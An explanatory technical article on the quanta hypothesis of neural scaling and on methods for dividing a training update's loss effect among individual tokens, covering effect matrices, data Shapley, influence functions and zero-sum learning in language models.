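# Dividing one training update's effect on the loss among tokens, and using per-token loss effects to find discrete skills in language models

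## Token losses, gradient updates and the idea of discrete skills

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Training makes many small changes to the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Each change improves some predictions and worsens others. Progress is usually tracked by the average prediction error, called the loss, which falls smoothly. Some researchers have studied individual predictions instead, hoping to find the separate skills and pieces of knowledge that a model acquires during training. Their methods rest on the conjecture that what a model learns comes in discrete units.

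### Tokens, losses and updates

Models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A *token instance* ("token" for short) is one token at one position in one document, predicted from the text before it. If each word is one token, the two occurrences of "Lovelace" in "Ada Lovelace wrote the notes that Ada Lovelace signed" are different token instances. Predicting the first requires a fact about a nineteenth-century mathematician, but a model can predict the second by copying the word that followed "Ada" earlier in the sentence.

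The *token loss* at a position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token there. The loss is 0.69 nats (natural logarithm) or 1 bit (base 2) when that probability is one half, and zero when it is 1. The *mean loss* is the average of the token losses over a batch of text or a test set.

The *gradient* of a loss is a list with one entry per weight, each entry giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A *token gradient* is the gradient of a single token's loss, and since the mean loss is an average, its gradient is the average of the token gradients. An *update* is one optimizer step, which changes the weights once from one batch. In plain gradient descent the new weights are

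$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the mean loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also rescales the step for each weight separately, from a running record of recent gradients. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at some point in training.

Suppose one update raises the probability of the second "Lovelace" from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers that of "signed" from 0.10 to 0.09. The loss falls by 0.18 nats on "Lovelace" and rises by 0.11 on "signed". These changes are the update's *loss effects* on the two tokens. Their average is a fall of about 0.04 nats, which doesn't show that the update had larger, opposite effects on the two tokens.

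The mean loss can also mislead at a single checkpoint. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the loss on about ten million tokens for several models in the Pythia suite, which are openly available language models of different sizes. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, but they added almost nothing to the mean, which came mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits.

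### The quanta hypothesis

Mean loss falls as a power law in model size and the amount of data. Multiplying either by a fixed factor shrinks the part of the loss that training can still remove by a fixed factor. But particular abilities often seem to appear abruptly as models get larger. Michaud and colleagues aimed to explain both observations together.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* conjectures that what a model must learn to predict text breaks up into indivisible modules, called *quanta* by analogy with Max Planck's packets of energy. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm, and a model has either learned it or not. Some quanta help on many tokens and others on very few, and the paper conjectures that these use frequencies follow a power law. A well-trained network learns the quanta roughly in order of frequency, because the common ones reduce the mean loss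 most. A larger network, or one trained for longer, learns more of them in the same order.

The power law in the loss follows in a few lines. Rank the quanta $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ from most to least used, and let the probability that a randomly chosen token depends on quantum $k$ be

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that each token depends on exactly one quantum, and that its loss is $b$ before the model learns that quantum and $a$ afterwards. Once the model has learned the first $n$, the mean loss is

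$$L_n = \sum_{k \le n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k>n} b\,p_k = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k .$$

The excess over $a$ is therefore proportional to the total frequency of the quanta still missing. Replacing that sum by the integral of $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ from $n$ to infinity, which equals $n^{-\alpha}/\alpha$, gives

$$L_n - a \approx \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\; n^{-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, doubling the number of learned quanta removes about 24% of the remaining excess loss. The result does not depend on $a$ and $b$ being the same for every quantum. If the model predicts from token frequencies alone before it learns a quantum, so that $b_k = -\log p_k$, and learning the quantum reduces the loss to zero, the same power law holds with a logarithmic correction.

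Relating $n$ to measurable quantities requires further assumptions. If every quantum occupies the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to model size and the loss falls with exponent $\alpha$. If a model needs some threshold number of examples to learn a quantum, $n$ grows as the amount of data to the power $1/(\alpha+1)$, and the exponent for data is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. The exponent for training steps is also $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$ if the time to learn a quantum is proportional to $1/p_k$. The experiments below show that this last condition is the weakest of these assumptions.

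Frequency alone cannot explain the order in which quanta are learned either. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, argue that the time to acquire a quantum is proportional to its "conditional complexity" divided by its frequency. Conditional complexity is how hard the computation is to learn given those the model already has. For example, the function $x^8$ may be hard for a network to learn directly, even if every training example calls for it, but much easier once the network has learned to square. Michaud and colleagues had treated the quanta as independent, and listed this as a limitation of their model.

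### A task in which the skills are known

Nobody has a list of the skills that ordinary text requires, so Michaud and colleagues built a task whose skills are known in advance. The parity of a string of bits is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. In *sparse parity*, the answer is the parity of the bits at a few fixed positions, which the network has to learn. *Multitask sparse parity* combines many such problems in one dataset. Each input begins with control bits, exactly one of which is on, and that bit selects the subtask. Random task bits follow. If subtask 2 depends on positions 2 and 7, the correct answer whenever the second control bit is on is the parity of task bits 2 and 7, and the other task bits don't affect it.

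The main experiment had 500 subtasks, 100 task bits and three relevant positions per subtask. Subtask $i$ appeared with probability proportional to $i^{-1.4}$, which is the law above with $\alpha = 0.4$. The most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest, which averaged roughly one example per batch of 20,000. Michaud and colleagues used Adam to train small networks with a single hidden layer.

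The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped steeply. The drops came at different times, generally earlier for more frequent subtasks, and the mean loss over all 500 subtasks declined smoothly. The same pattern appeared across network widths and training set sizes. A network failed at a given subtask below a certain scale and succeeded above it. In a similar set of 64 parity tasks, Minniti and colleagues later found that the transition in the weighted mean was 22.6 times broader than that of the median task.

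*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest explanation of why the drops should be so steep. Its simplified model represents the strength of each skill as the product of two parameters, which stand in for two layers of a network. Each parameter's gradient contains the other as a factor, so both grow slowly while they are small, and each speeds up as the other grows. The skill's strength therefore follows an S-shaped curve, with a long flat start, a fast rise and then saturation. Every skill follows the same curve with its time axis stretched in proportion to $1/p_k$. After fitting one constant to a network that learned a single skill, Nam and colleagues could predict when a two-layer network would learn each of five skills. However, their model has the skills built in, whereas a real network has to discover them, and the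 fitted constant stands in for that extra delay.

The theory predicts the exponents less well. For $\alpha = 0.4$, it predicts that the loss falls with training steps with an exponent of about 0.29, but Michaud and colleagues measured about 0.45. Part of the gap arises because rare subtasks took less time to learn than expected, with learning time growing as $p_k^{-0.81}$ instead of $p_k^{-1}$. Using 0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. The exponent for network size was lower than predicted when $\alpha$ was small and higher when it was large. The exponent for data also differed from the prediction at small $\alpha$, although the number of subtasks learned there grew about as predicted. Michaud and colleagues suspect that this mismatch arose because they stopped training early, which cut short the learning of some subtasks.

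The optimizer probably explains the result for steps. Liu, Liu and colleagues, including Michaud, point out in *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) that learning time proportional to $1/p_k$ makes sense for plain gradient descent, where a task ten times rarer contributes a tenth of the gradient. In one test with Adam, a parity task ten times rarer than another took only about twice as long to learn. An optimizer that uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every weight by a fixed amount is the extreme case. While the common task is still unlearned, its much larger gradient determines nearly all the signs, and the model makes little progress on the rare task. Once the model has learned the common task, that task's gradient shrinks to almost nothing, and the rare task gets full-size updates. The model therefore learns skills one after another at even intervals, like falling dominoes, and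 the predicted exponent for steps becomes $\alpha$.

Liu and colleagues reran multitask sparse parity under four settings of Adam. With the best-performing settings, the exponents tended to lie between the two predictions, which are 0.29 and 0.40 for $\alpha = 0.4$. The original exponent of 0.45 is above that range, so the optimizer explains why it was higher than predicted, but perhaps not the full size of the gap.

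### Tokens that depend on several skills

Every example in multitask sparse parity needs exactly one skill. Michaud and colleagues call these examples *monogenic*, after traits like cystic fibrosis that depend on a single gene. The prediction of a *polygenic* token depends on several skills.

Another artificial task gives the clearest example of what a polygenic loss curve should look like. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) introduced a version of multitask sparse parity with composite subtasks, in which a network might have to find the parity of six bits where each component needs three. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 composed tasks, each the NAND of the task's own parity and a parity shared by all the tasks. NAND outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1. A network that has learned only a task's own parity can determine the answer when that parity is 0, which is half the time,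 and must guess otherwise, so its average loss should be half a bit. The loss on the task they single out did plateau near half a bit, then collapsed when the network learned the shared parity.

The pattern is less clear in natural text. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of increasing size, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several. Under the hypothesis, most tokens are therefore polygenic, meaning that several quanta affect their loss. This reading can fit almost any curve, since many small steps would also produce a perfectly smooth decline. Michaud and colleagues concede that it could be more parsimonious to treat learning as fundamentally smooth. They also had only one training run per model size, so some of the sharp drops may be noise. Minniti and colleagues note that even a real sharp drop need not mark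 a single quantum, because several computations that appear together would look the same.

### Features, circuits and induction heads

A loss curve does not show where in the network a skill resides. Researchers who study the insides of models describe this in terms of features and circuits. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text), and that can influence later computation. A *circuit* is a set of connected components or features that together compute a behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by switching off or altering its parts and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

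The best-known example is the *induction head*, which copies a continuation seen earlier in the text. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain many attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. In the sentence about Ada Lovelace, an induction head at the second "Ada" attends to the token that followed the first "Ada" and raises the probability of "Lovelace". It relies on heads in earlier layers that mark each position with the token just before it, so the mechanism is a circuit rather than a single part. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, identified induction heads in large models by their copying behaviour, because the weights of large models are much harder to analyse directly. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) intervened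 by removing the 1% and then the 3% of heads that scored highest on matching earlier text, and concluded that large models need induction heads to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt.

Induction heads look like a good candidate for a quantum. They help predict a very large number of tokens, and Olsson and colleagues found that they form in an abrupt transition during training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that the timing shifts with the batch size and with the length of text the model sees at once, so the data alone do not determine it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) gives stronger evidence that the tokens and the circuit correspond closely, though not exactly. When the tokens predictable by induction were left out of the training loss, the usual abrupt transitions did not appear, and the heads' tendency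 to match earlier text weakened but did not vanish. Training on other tokens may strengthen some of the same machinery, and part of the tendency seems to exist in the random weights before training begins.

In that experiment the researchers already knew the circuit and could select its tokens with a simple rule. For most of what a language model can do, no one knows the circuit or has such a rule. Michaud and colleagues made a first attempt to work without either by grouping tokens with similar gradients. It is still unknown whether training's effects on individual token losses contain enough information to recover discrete skills that no one has listed beforehand.

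## How one update's effect on the loss is divided among tokens

Finding skills from loss effects first requires calculating those effects and tracing each one to the tokens that caused it. For a small step of plain gradient descent, both calculations require only the token gradients.

### The effect matrix

Consider a batch of $N$ tokens. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss of token $i$, and $g_i$ its gradient at the current weights. A step of plain gradient descent moves the weights by

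$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j ,$$

and token $j$'s share of that movement is $-\eta g_j/N$. When the weights move a short distance, a loss changes by approximately the inner product of its gradient with the movement, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The loss effect on token $i$ is therefore

$$\Delta \ell_i \;\approx\; g_i\cdot\Delta\theta \;=\; -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_i\cdot g_j .$$

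The *effect matrix* is a table of the terms in the sum, with one entry for each pair of tokens. The entry $E_{ij} = -\frac{\eta}{N}\,g_i\cdot g_j$ is the change in token $i$'s loss due to token $j$'s share of the update. Token $j$'s share lowers token $i$'s loss, making the entry negative, if the two tokens' gradients point in similar directions, and raises it if they point in opposing directions. Diagonal entries are never positive, because a token's share of a small step cannot raise its own loss.

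Suppose a model has two weights, the learning rate is 0.1, and a batch contains three tokens with gradients $g_1=(2,0)$, $g_2=(1,1)$ and $g_3=(-1,0)$. The mean gradient is $(0.667, 0.333)$, so the update is $(-0.067, -0.033)$. The effect matrix, rounded to three decimals, is:

| | Share of token 1 | Share of token 2 | Share of token 3 | Loss effect (row sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of token 1 | −0.133 | −0.067 | +0.067 | −0.133 |
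| Loss of token 2 | −0.067 | −0.067 | +0.033 | −0.100 |
| Loss of token 3 | +0.067 | +0.033 | −0.033 | +0.067 |
| Column sum | −0.133 | −0.100 | +0.067 | −0.167 |

Token 3's own share lowers its loss by 0.033, but the shares of tokens 1 and 2 raise it by 0.100, so its loss goes up. The mean loss changes by a third of the total in the corner, which is −0.056.

A row sum gives the total change in one token's loss. A column sum gives the total effect of one token's share of the update on all the losses in the batch, and dividing it by $N$ gives that token's contribution to the change in the mean loss. Token 1 contributed −0.044, token 2 −0.033, and token 3 +0.022.

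In this example, each token's row sum equals its column sum. This always holds for plain gradient descent measured on its own batch, because $g_i\cdot g_j = g_j\cdot g_i$. The tokens whose losses fell the most are therefore also the ones that contributed most to lowering the mean loss.

### Held-out tokens, momentum and Adam

The match disappears when the losses are measured on tokens outside the batch. A held-out token has a row in the matrix but no column, because its gradient was not part of the update. Suppose a fourth, held-out token has gradient $(0,1)$. Its loss falls by 0.033, entirely because of token 2. Token 1 contributes nothing to this fall, although it contributed most to the fall in the batch's mean loss.

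*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses this arrangement. Its method, In-Run Data Shapley, scores each training sequence by its contribution to the loss on held-out validation text at every update that used the sequence, then sums these scores over the training run. To first order, a sequence's score at one update is minus the learning rate times the inner product of its gradient with the validation gradient. Wang and colleagues note that the total matches the ideal form of TracIn, an earlier method by Garima Pruthi and colleagues. To save computation and memory, the practical version of TracIn used only some checkpoints and only the last layer's gradients, and both shortcuts can distort the scores.

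In-Run Data Shapley needs the validation text before training starts, a limitation that *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) also stresses. Researchers who choose that text later can only approximate the scores from saved checkpoints.

Momentum causes a different problem, because it makes each update depend on earlier batches as well as the current one. Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, write out this dependence for AdamW, the version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If $\bar g_s$ is the mean gradient of the batch at step $s$, counting from zero, the update at step $t$ is

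$$\Delta\theta_t = -\eta \sum_{s\le t} c_{t,s}\,\frac{\bar g_s}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} \;-\; \eta\lambda\theta_t, \qquad c_{t,s}=\frac{(1-\beta_1)\,\beta_1^{\,t-s}}{1-\beta_1^{\,t+1}} .$$

Here $\hat v_t$ is a separate running average of squared gradients for each weight, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ sets how fast the weights shrink. With $\beta_1=0.9$, the setting Wang and colleagues used, the current batch gets about a tenth of the total weighting in the sum once training is under way, and the latest ten batches together get about 65%. A complete effect matrix therefore needs columns for tokens from earlier batches, and one more for the shrinking, which does not come from any token.

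Adam's denominator is harder to deal with because it depends on the gradients of all the tokens. Rescaling each weight by a fixed number would leave the matrix symmetric, but with Adam's denominator there is no unique way to define each token's contribution to the update. The three-token example shows this if the step is Adam's first. With no history, the numerator and denominator have the same size, so every weight moves by the learning rate in the direction that lowers the mean loss, and the update is $(-0.1,-0.1)$.

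One way to divide this step is to hold the denominators at their actual values. Token 3's share is then $(+0.05, 0)$, which opposes the push from the other two tokens. Another way is to remove each token in turn and recompute the step. Removing token 3 doesn't change the direction of either movement, so the step is still $(-0.1,-0.1)$ and token 3's share is zero. In this example, the shares add up to the actual step under both rules, even though the rules give token 3 different shares.

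Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, hold Adam's record of earlier steps fixed and approximate the denominator linearly around its previous value. Scores from the full Adam-aware formula correlated at more than 0.99 with the changes in loss from explicit one-step Adam updates, while plain gradient inner products correlated at 0.84. The paper's abstract gives 0.11 for the plain inner products, which appears to come from comparing scores across separate training runs.

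The two groups disagree about how much this matters. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter language model, using AdamW, but scored the training data with plain inner products. When the validation text paraphrased a training passage, the original still ranked first out of about 320,000. Ding and colleagues ran a similar test on a smaller model with far less data. Plain inner products ranked the original about 150th out of roughly 1,000, while Adam-aware scores ranked it about 7th. A plain inner product can therefore be a poor guide to what an Adam update did, but the two tests used different models, datasets and amounts of training, so they don't show how large the error would be in another model.

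### Calculating the effects

The simplest method is to compute each token's loss before and after the update. This takes two forward passes and gives the exact effect on every token's loss, with any optimizer. But it gives only the total effect on each token (the row sum), so it doesn't show which training tokens caused the change.

A forward-mode derivative gives the first-order version and is more flexible. As the model processes the text, the calculation also tracks how fast each activation would change if the weights moved in some chosen direction $v$. One pass gives $g_i\cdot v$ for every token in the text, without forming any of the gradients $g_i$. The choice of direction determines what the result means:

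- If $v$ is the actual update, the pass gives the first-order loss effect on every token.
- If $v$ is one training token's share of the update, it gives that token's column of the effect matrix.
- If $v$ is the gradient of some held-out loss and the pass runs over the training batch, it gives $g_j\cdot v$ for every training token $j$. Multiplying by $-\eta/N$ gives each token's contribution to that held-out loss under plain gradient descent.

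Computing a single row, a single column or a set of totals therefore takes little compute, but the full matrix needs one pass for each of its $N$ columns. Wang and colleagues used batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 16,384 tokens in all, which give a matrix of about 268 million entries. Storing all the token gradients and multiplying them would take far more memory. For a model with 124 million parameters, one gradient takes about half a gigabyte at four bytes per number, so the batch would need about eight terabytes.

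In-Run Data Shapley avoids storing gradients by means of the *ghost dot-product*. It exploits the structure of a linear layer, which multiplies an input vector $a$ by a matrix of weights $W$. If each example uses the layer once, the gradient of example $i$'s loss with respect to $W$ is the outer product of $a_i$ and $b_i$, where $b_i$ is the gradient of that loss with respect to the layer's output. The inner product of two such gradients is

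$$(a_i\otimes b_i)\cdot(a_j\otimes b_j) = (a_i\cdot a_j)\,(b_i\cdot b_j).$$

For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, as in the smallest GPT-2, each gradient has about 2.4 million entries. The formula replaces the inner product of two gradients with two short ones, of length 768 and 3,072. Backpropagation already produces all the $a$ and $b$ vectors, so one backward pass over the training batch and the validation text is enough. In Wang and colleagues' tests, training with first-order scoring ran at nearly normal speed, and more than 30 times faster than with a direct implementation. Ding and colleagues' adaptation for Adam kept 95% of normal training speed. Its scores are approximate, but they correlated at 0.98 with those from the full formula.

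### Why individual tokens cost more than sequences

These savings apply to whole sequences. They don't carry over directly to the tokens within a sequence, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. To predict the second "Lovelace" in the sentence about Ada Lovelace, the model draws on computations at all the earlier words, including the first "Lovelace". Changing a weight changes each of those computations. For one linear layer, the gradient of token $i$'s loss is therefore a sum over all the positions before it,

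$$g_i = \sum_{t<i} a_t\otimes b_t^{(i)},$$

where $a_t$ is the layer's input at position $t$, and $b_t^{(i)}$ is the gradient of token $i$'s loss with respect to the layer's output there.

At each position, backpropagation on the total loss of a sequence gives the sum of the vectors $b_t^{(i)}$ over all later targets, not the separate vectors. The ghost dot-product works only when one example's activations don't affect another example's loss. This holds for separate sequences, but within a sequence, a token's activations can affect the loss on later tokens. Recovering the vectors for each target takes a separate backward calculation per token, so a 1,024-token sequence needs 1,024 of them. The inner product of two token gradients then requires a sum over pairs of positions.

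Even for whole sequences, the sum over pairs of positions reduces the savings. Wang and colleagues calculate that for sequences of length $T$ and a layer with $d_1$ inputs and $d_2$ outputs, the ghost method saves memory only if $2T^2 < d_1d_2$. With 1,024 tokens and the layer described above, the two sides are about 2.1 million and 2.4 million, so the saving is small. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, forming the sequence's gradient directly uses less memory.

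Models that run the same layers several times also reuse weights. *Step-Resolved Data Attribution for Looped Transformers* splits a training example's influence among those repeated passes and uses compressed sketches instead of stored gradients.

### Tokens as targets and as context

Researchers can also group the terms of a sequence's gradient by position. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, mainly use this grouping to show which parts of a training sequence matter. They add up the terms at position $t$ for all later targets. This takes little compute, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the token at position $t$, because the activations there carry information from earlier tokens and the gradients carry information from later ones. If the model gathers information about a sentence at its full stop, the full stop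 could receive a high score even though its own identity hardly mattered. The scores are also offset by one place, so if a model learns from predicting "George" in "President George Washington", the highlighted word is "President".

Dividing the effect among tokens is difficult because a token plays two roles in training. It is a target with its own loss, which the update is meant to reduce. It is also context that affects how the model predicts later targets, and therefore their gradients. Grosse and colleagues separate the two roles by asking how a model's answer to a query would change if the token were erased in one role but not the other.

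Their calculation uses *influence functions*, which estimate how a trained model would change if a training sequence counted slightly more. In place of a plain inner product, an influence function uses the inner product of the training gradient with a vector

$$p = G^{-1}\nabla\log P(\text{query}),$$

where $G$ is an approximation to the curvature of the loss. To erase a token as a target means to drop its loss from the training objective. The influence of that loss is proportional to the rate at which the token's log-probability changes as the weights move along $p$. Grosse and colleagues evaluate the log-probabilities of all the tokens at the current weights and again after a small movement along $p$, then divide the differences by the size of the movement. Two forward passes are enough for every token in the sequence, once $p$ is known.

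A token's effect as context is harder to define, since there is no obvious way to remove a word from a sentence and leave everything else in place. Grosse and colleagues scale the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input, and treat scaling to zero as erasure. They measure how sensitive the sequence's total log-probability is to that scaling at the same two settings of the weights and take the difference, which requires two backward passes. They say they didn't find a satisfying way to define the erasure of an input token, and an embedding of zeros may well be an input the model has never encountered.

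They tried both calculations on a model with 52 billion parameters and the query "Water is composed of", which the model completes with "hydrogen and oxygen". The most influential training sequence they found contains almost the same sentence. In that sequence, "water" had the most influence as context, and "hydrogen" had the most as a target. The simpler scores by position could not separate the two roles.

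The effect matrix covers only the first role. It attributes whatever the model learns from predicting the second "Lovelace" to that token, and doesn't show that the first "Ada Lovelace" made the copying possible. Without the first mention, the second would have a different gradient, which might reinforce memory of a name instead of copying. Groups of tokens found from these gradients are therefore groups of predictions, each of which depends on all the text before it.

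### The error of the linear approximation

A token's gradient changes during the step because the loss is curved, so first-order effects, which treat it as constant, are approximate. The exact change in a token's loss is the inner product of the change in the weights with the token's average gradient along the path from the old weights to the new ones.

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, used this fact to build Loss Change Allocation, a method that divides the change in loss among weights instead of tokens. It multiplies each weight's movement by that weight's entry in the average gradient. In the three-token example, the first-order version assigns −0.044 to the first weight and −0.011 to the second, which again adds up to −0.056. Under plain gradient descent, these first-order numbers can never be positive on the batch used for the update, but they can be on the whole training set,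 where Lan and colleagues measured the loss. On two image tasks, between 50% and 58% of the weights that had any effect lowered the loss at a typical step. POLCA, a later extension, divides loss changes by token and by direction in weight space.

To approximate the average gradient, Lan and colleagues used Simpson's rule, which combines the gradients at the start, the midpoint and the end of the step with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6. They divided the step more finely until the error in the loss change at each update was below 0.001 and the accumulated error over training was below 1%. The same correction works for tokens. Replacing $g_i$ with its average along the path, $\tilde g_i$, gives

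$$E_{ij} = -\frac{\eta}{N}\,\tilde g_i\cdot g_j ,$$

and each row now adds up to the exact change in that token's loss. The matrix is no longer symmetric, however. The gradient for the affected token is an average over the whole step, while the gradient for the contributing token comes from the start, where the optimizer computed it. Even for plain gradient descent on its own batch, the link between row sums and column sums is then only approximate.

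In-Run Data Shapley treats curvature through the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Imagine adding the tokens' shares to the update one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the loss changes when each share is added. A token's Shapley value is its average over all the orders. If the loss is linear, a share has the same effect in any order, so the value is just the entry $E_{ij}$. With curvature, the effect depends on which other shares are already present. To second order, token $j$'s contribution to the change in token $i$'s loss is

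$$-\frac{\eta}{N}\,g_i\cdot g_j \;+\; \frac{\eta^2}{2N^2}\; g_j^{\top} H_i \sum_{k} g_k ,$$

where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of token $i$'s loss. If a batch contains many near-copies of a token, the second term usually reduces the credit each copy gets.

Suppose token 1's loss in the example curves upward equally in all directions, with second derivative 6. The linear estimate of its loss effect is −0.133, and the curvature adds 0.017, for a true effect of −0.117. The second-order formula changes the three tokens' contributions from −0.133, −0.067 and +0.067 to −0.120, −0.057 and +0.060. Averaging the gradient along the path gives exactly the same numbers, as it does whenever a loss is quadratic over the step.

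Wang and colleagues compared predicted and actual loss changes on GPT-2. At a learning rate of 0.001, the first-order error was generally below 5% and the second-order error below 2%. At 0.0001, the errors were generally below 10% and 4%. They attribute the larger relative errors at the smaller rate to numerical problems, since the loss changes there are very small. The first- and second-order approximations also ranked training passages nearly the same way. However, these tests used simulated plain gradient steps and measured loss on whole sequences. They also discarded the 20% most extreme errors to exclude cases where the true change was close to zero. Relative errors on individual tokens could be larger, since a token's loss effect can be close to zero when large contributions cancel.

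Eichin and colleagues extend exact path integration to a whole training run with AdamW. Their *tensor of influences* has an entry for every combination of training step, weight, training example, predicted example and output. Each entry is the training example's share of the weight's movement, including the part that momentum carries forward from earlier batches, multiplied by the rate at which the predicted output changes with that weight, averaged along the step. The entries and the effects of weight decay add up to the exact change in the model's output between the start and the end of training. The same derivation applies to a loss. It divides by Adam's actual denominators, so it follows the first of the two rules for dividing an Adam step described above, but its exactness doesn't show which rule is right.

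The formula is exact, but the average in it has to be approximated numerically. For a small transformer trained on modular addition, averaging over 10 points along each step reproduced only 75% of the model's predictions, while averaging over 100 reproduced all of them. For two image models, 10 points were nearly enough. For a run of 1,000 updates on a model with a million weights and 1,000 training examples, the full tensor would need a trillion entries for a single predicted loss, so in practice researchers sum over some of its dimensions without storing them. Eichin and colleagues divide the effect among whole training examples. Their derivation requires only that the batch loss be a weighted sum of separate losses, so it would also work for tokens, though separating their gradients would take extra computation.

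### The effect of one step and the effect of removing a token

All of these methods divide up changes that happened during an actual training run. They don't measure the effect of removing a token from training, which would change the weights that every later update starts from. Suppose a fact appears in two identical tokens and the model learns it fully. Each token gets half the credit for the fall in loss. But if either one were removed, the model might still learn the fact from the other, and the final loss would then be the same.

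A page's score also depends partly on when the model saw it during training. In Wang and colleagues' run, general web pages at first lowered the model's loss on a mathematical text, then briefly raised it, and later had almost no effect.

Some evidence suggests that the scores can still predict the effect of removing data in bulk. Wang and colleagues removed the roughly 16% of training sequences with negative total scores and trained GPT-2 again. The new model reached a given test loss in about 25% fewer updates. Ding and colleagues scored 5,000 training examples for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was 88.8% when they removed the lowest-scoring 10%, compared with 87.0% when they removed examples at random. When they removed 20%, the advantage shrank to 0.35 percentage points, or about three of the 872 test examples. Neither experiment tested removing individual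 tokens.

Influence functions are meant to estimate the effect of adding or removing training data, but Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates are poor for neural networks. Influence functions describe small changes around a trained model's weights. Grosse and colleagues expect them to miss the formation of complex circuits, and say that their own approximation cannot represent learning that requires several weight matrices to change together, as when induction heads form.

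One-step effects don't have this limitation, since they use the gradients at the weights the model had as the circuit formed. But they can be misleading about which examples mattered. For example, suppose the loss in the simplified model of Nam and colleagues is half the squared difference between 1 and the product of a skill's two parameters. A gradient step taken when both parameters are 0.5 then lowers the loss about 1,400 times as much as a step at the same learning rate taken when both are 0.01.

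Yet if every step uses an identical example of the skill, skipping any one step leaves the model exactly one step behind. The examples all matter equally to the final result, but the loss effects attribute nearly all the improvement to those the model trained on while the loss was falling steeply.

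## When the effects on different tokens cancel

The update in the three-token example lowers two losses and raises the third, so the mean falls by less than it would from the two improvements alone. In real training runs, this cancellation can offset most of the improvement. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* that it increases sharply at about the time a language model's progress slows. They call this *zero-sum learning*, in which token gradients oppose one another so consistently that the model can hardly improve on some tokens without getting worse on others.

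### Where progress slows

Mircea and colleagues trained six transformers, with 14 million to 472 million parameters, on the public training data of OLMo, an open language model. Each run made a single pass through the data, with 262,144 updates and about half a million tokens per batch. The learning rate rose for the first 2,000 updates and then stayed constant. They saved checkpoints at updates 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and measured token losses on held-out web text.

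With both axes logarithmic, each loss curve looks like a steep straight line followed by a shallow one. The paper's name for the slowdown between them is *loss deceleration*. To locate it, the researchers fitted the curve

$$L(t) = b\,t^{-c_0}\left(1+(t/t_d)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1 f},$$

where $c_0$ is the steepness of the first line, $t_d$ is the update at which the two lines cross, and $f$ sets how gradual the bend is. Long after the bend, the formula reduces to

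$$L_T \approx L_d\,(t_d/T)^{r_d},$$

where $L_d$ is the loss at which the lines cross, and $r_d = c_0 + c_1$ is the steepness of the second line. The fitted values give the following picture for three of the models:

| Parameters | Update at the bend | Loss at the bend | Fall per doubling of updates, before | Fall per doubling, after | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,900 | 4.05 | 11% | 0.9% | 3.88 |
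| 144 million | 6,000 | 3.25 | 14% | 1.6% | 2.99 |
| 472 million | 4,600 | 3.16 | 15% | 2.4% | 2.80 |

Larger models generally have a lower loss when they reach the bend, and they improve faster after it. OLMo's own models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, have similar loss curves, but too few early checkpoints exist to measure cancellation in them.

### How much of the improvement cancels

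The paper's measure of *destructive interference* compares the net change in the token losses with the total size of the changes:

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i |\Delta\ell_i|}.$$

$D$ is 0 if every token's loss moves in the same direction and 1 if the rises and falls cancel completely. In the three-token example, the loss effects are −0.133, −0.100 and +0.067. Their sizes add up to 0.300, but the net change is −0.167, so $D$ is 1 − 0.167/0.300 = 0.44.

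If $M$ is the average size of a token's loss change, the size of the change in the mean loss is exactly $M(1-D)$. In the example, $M$ is 0.100 and $M(1-D)$ is 0.056, as before.

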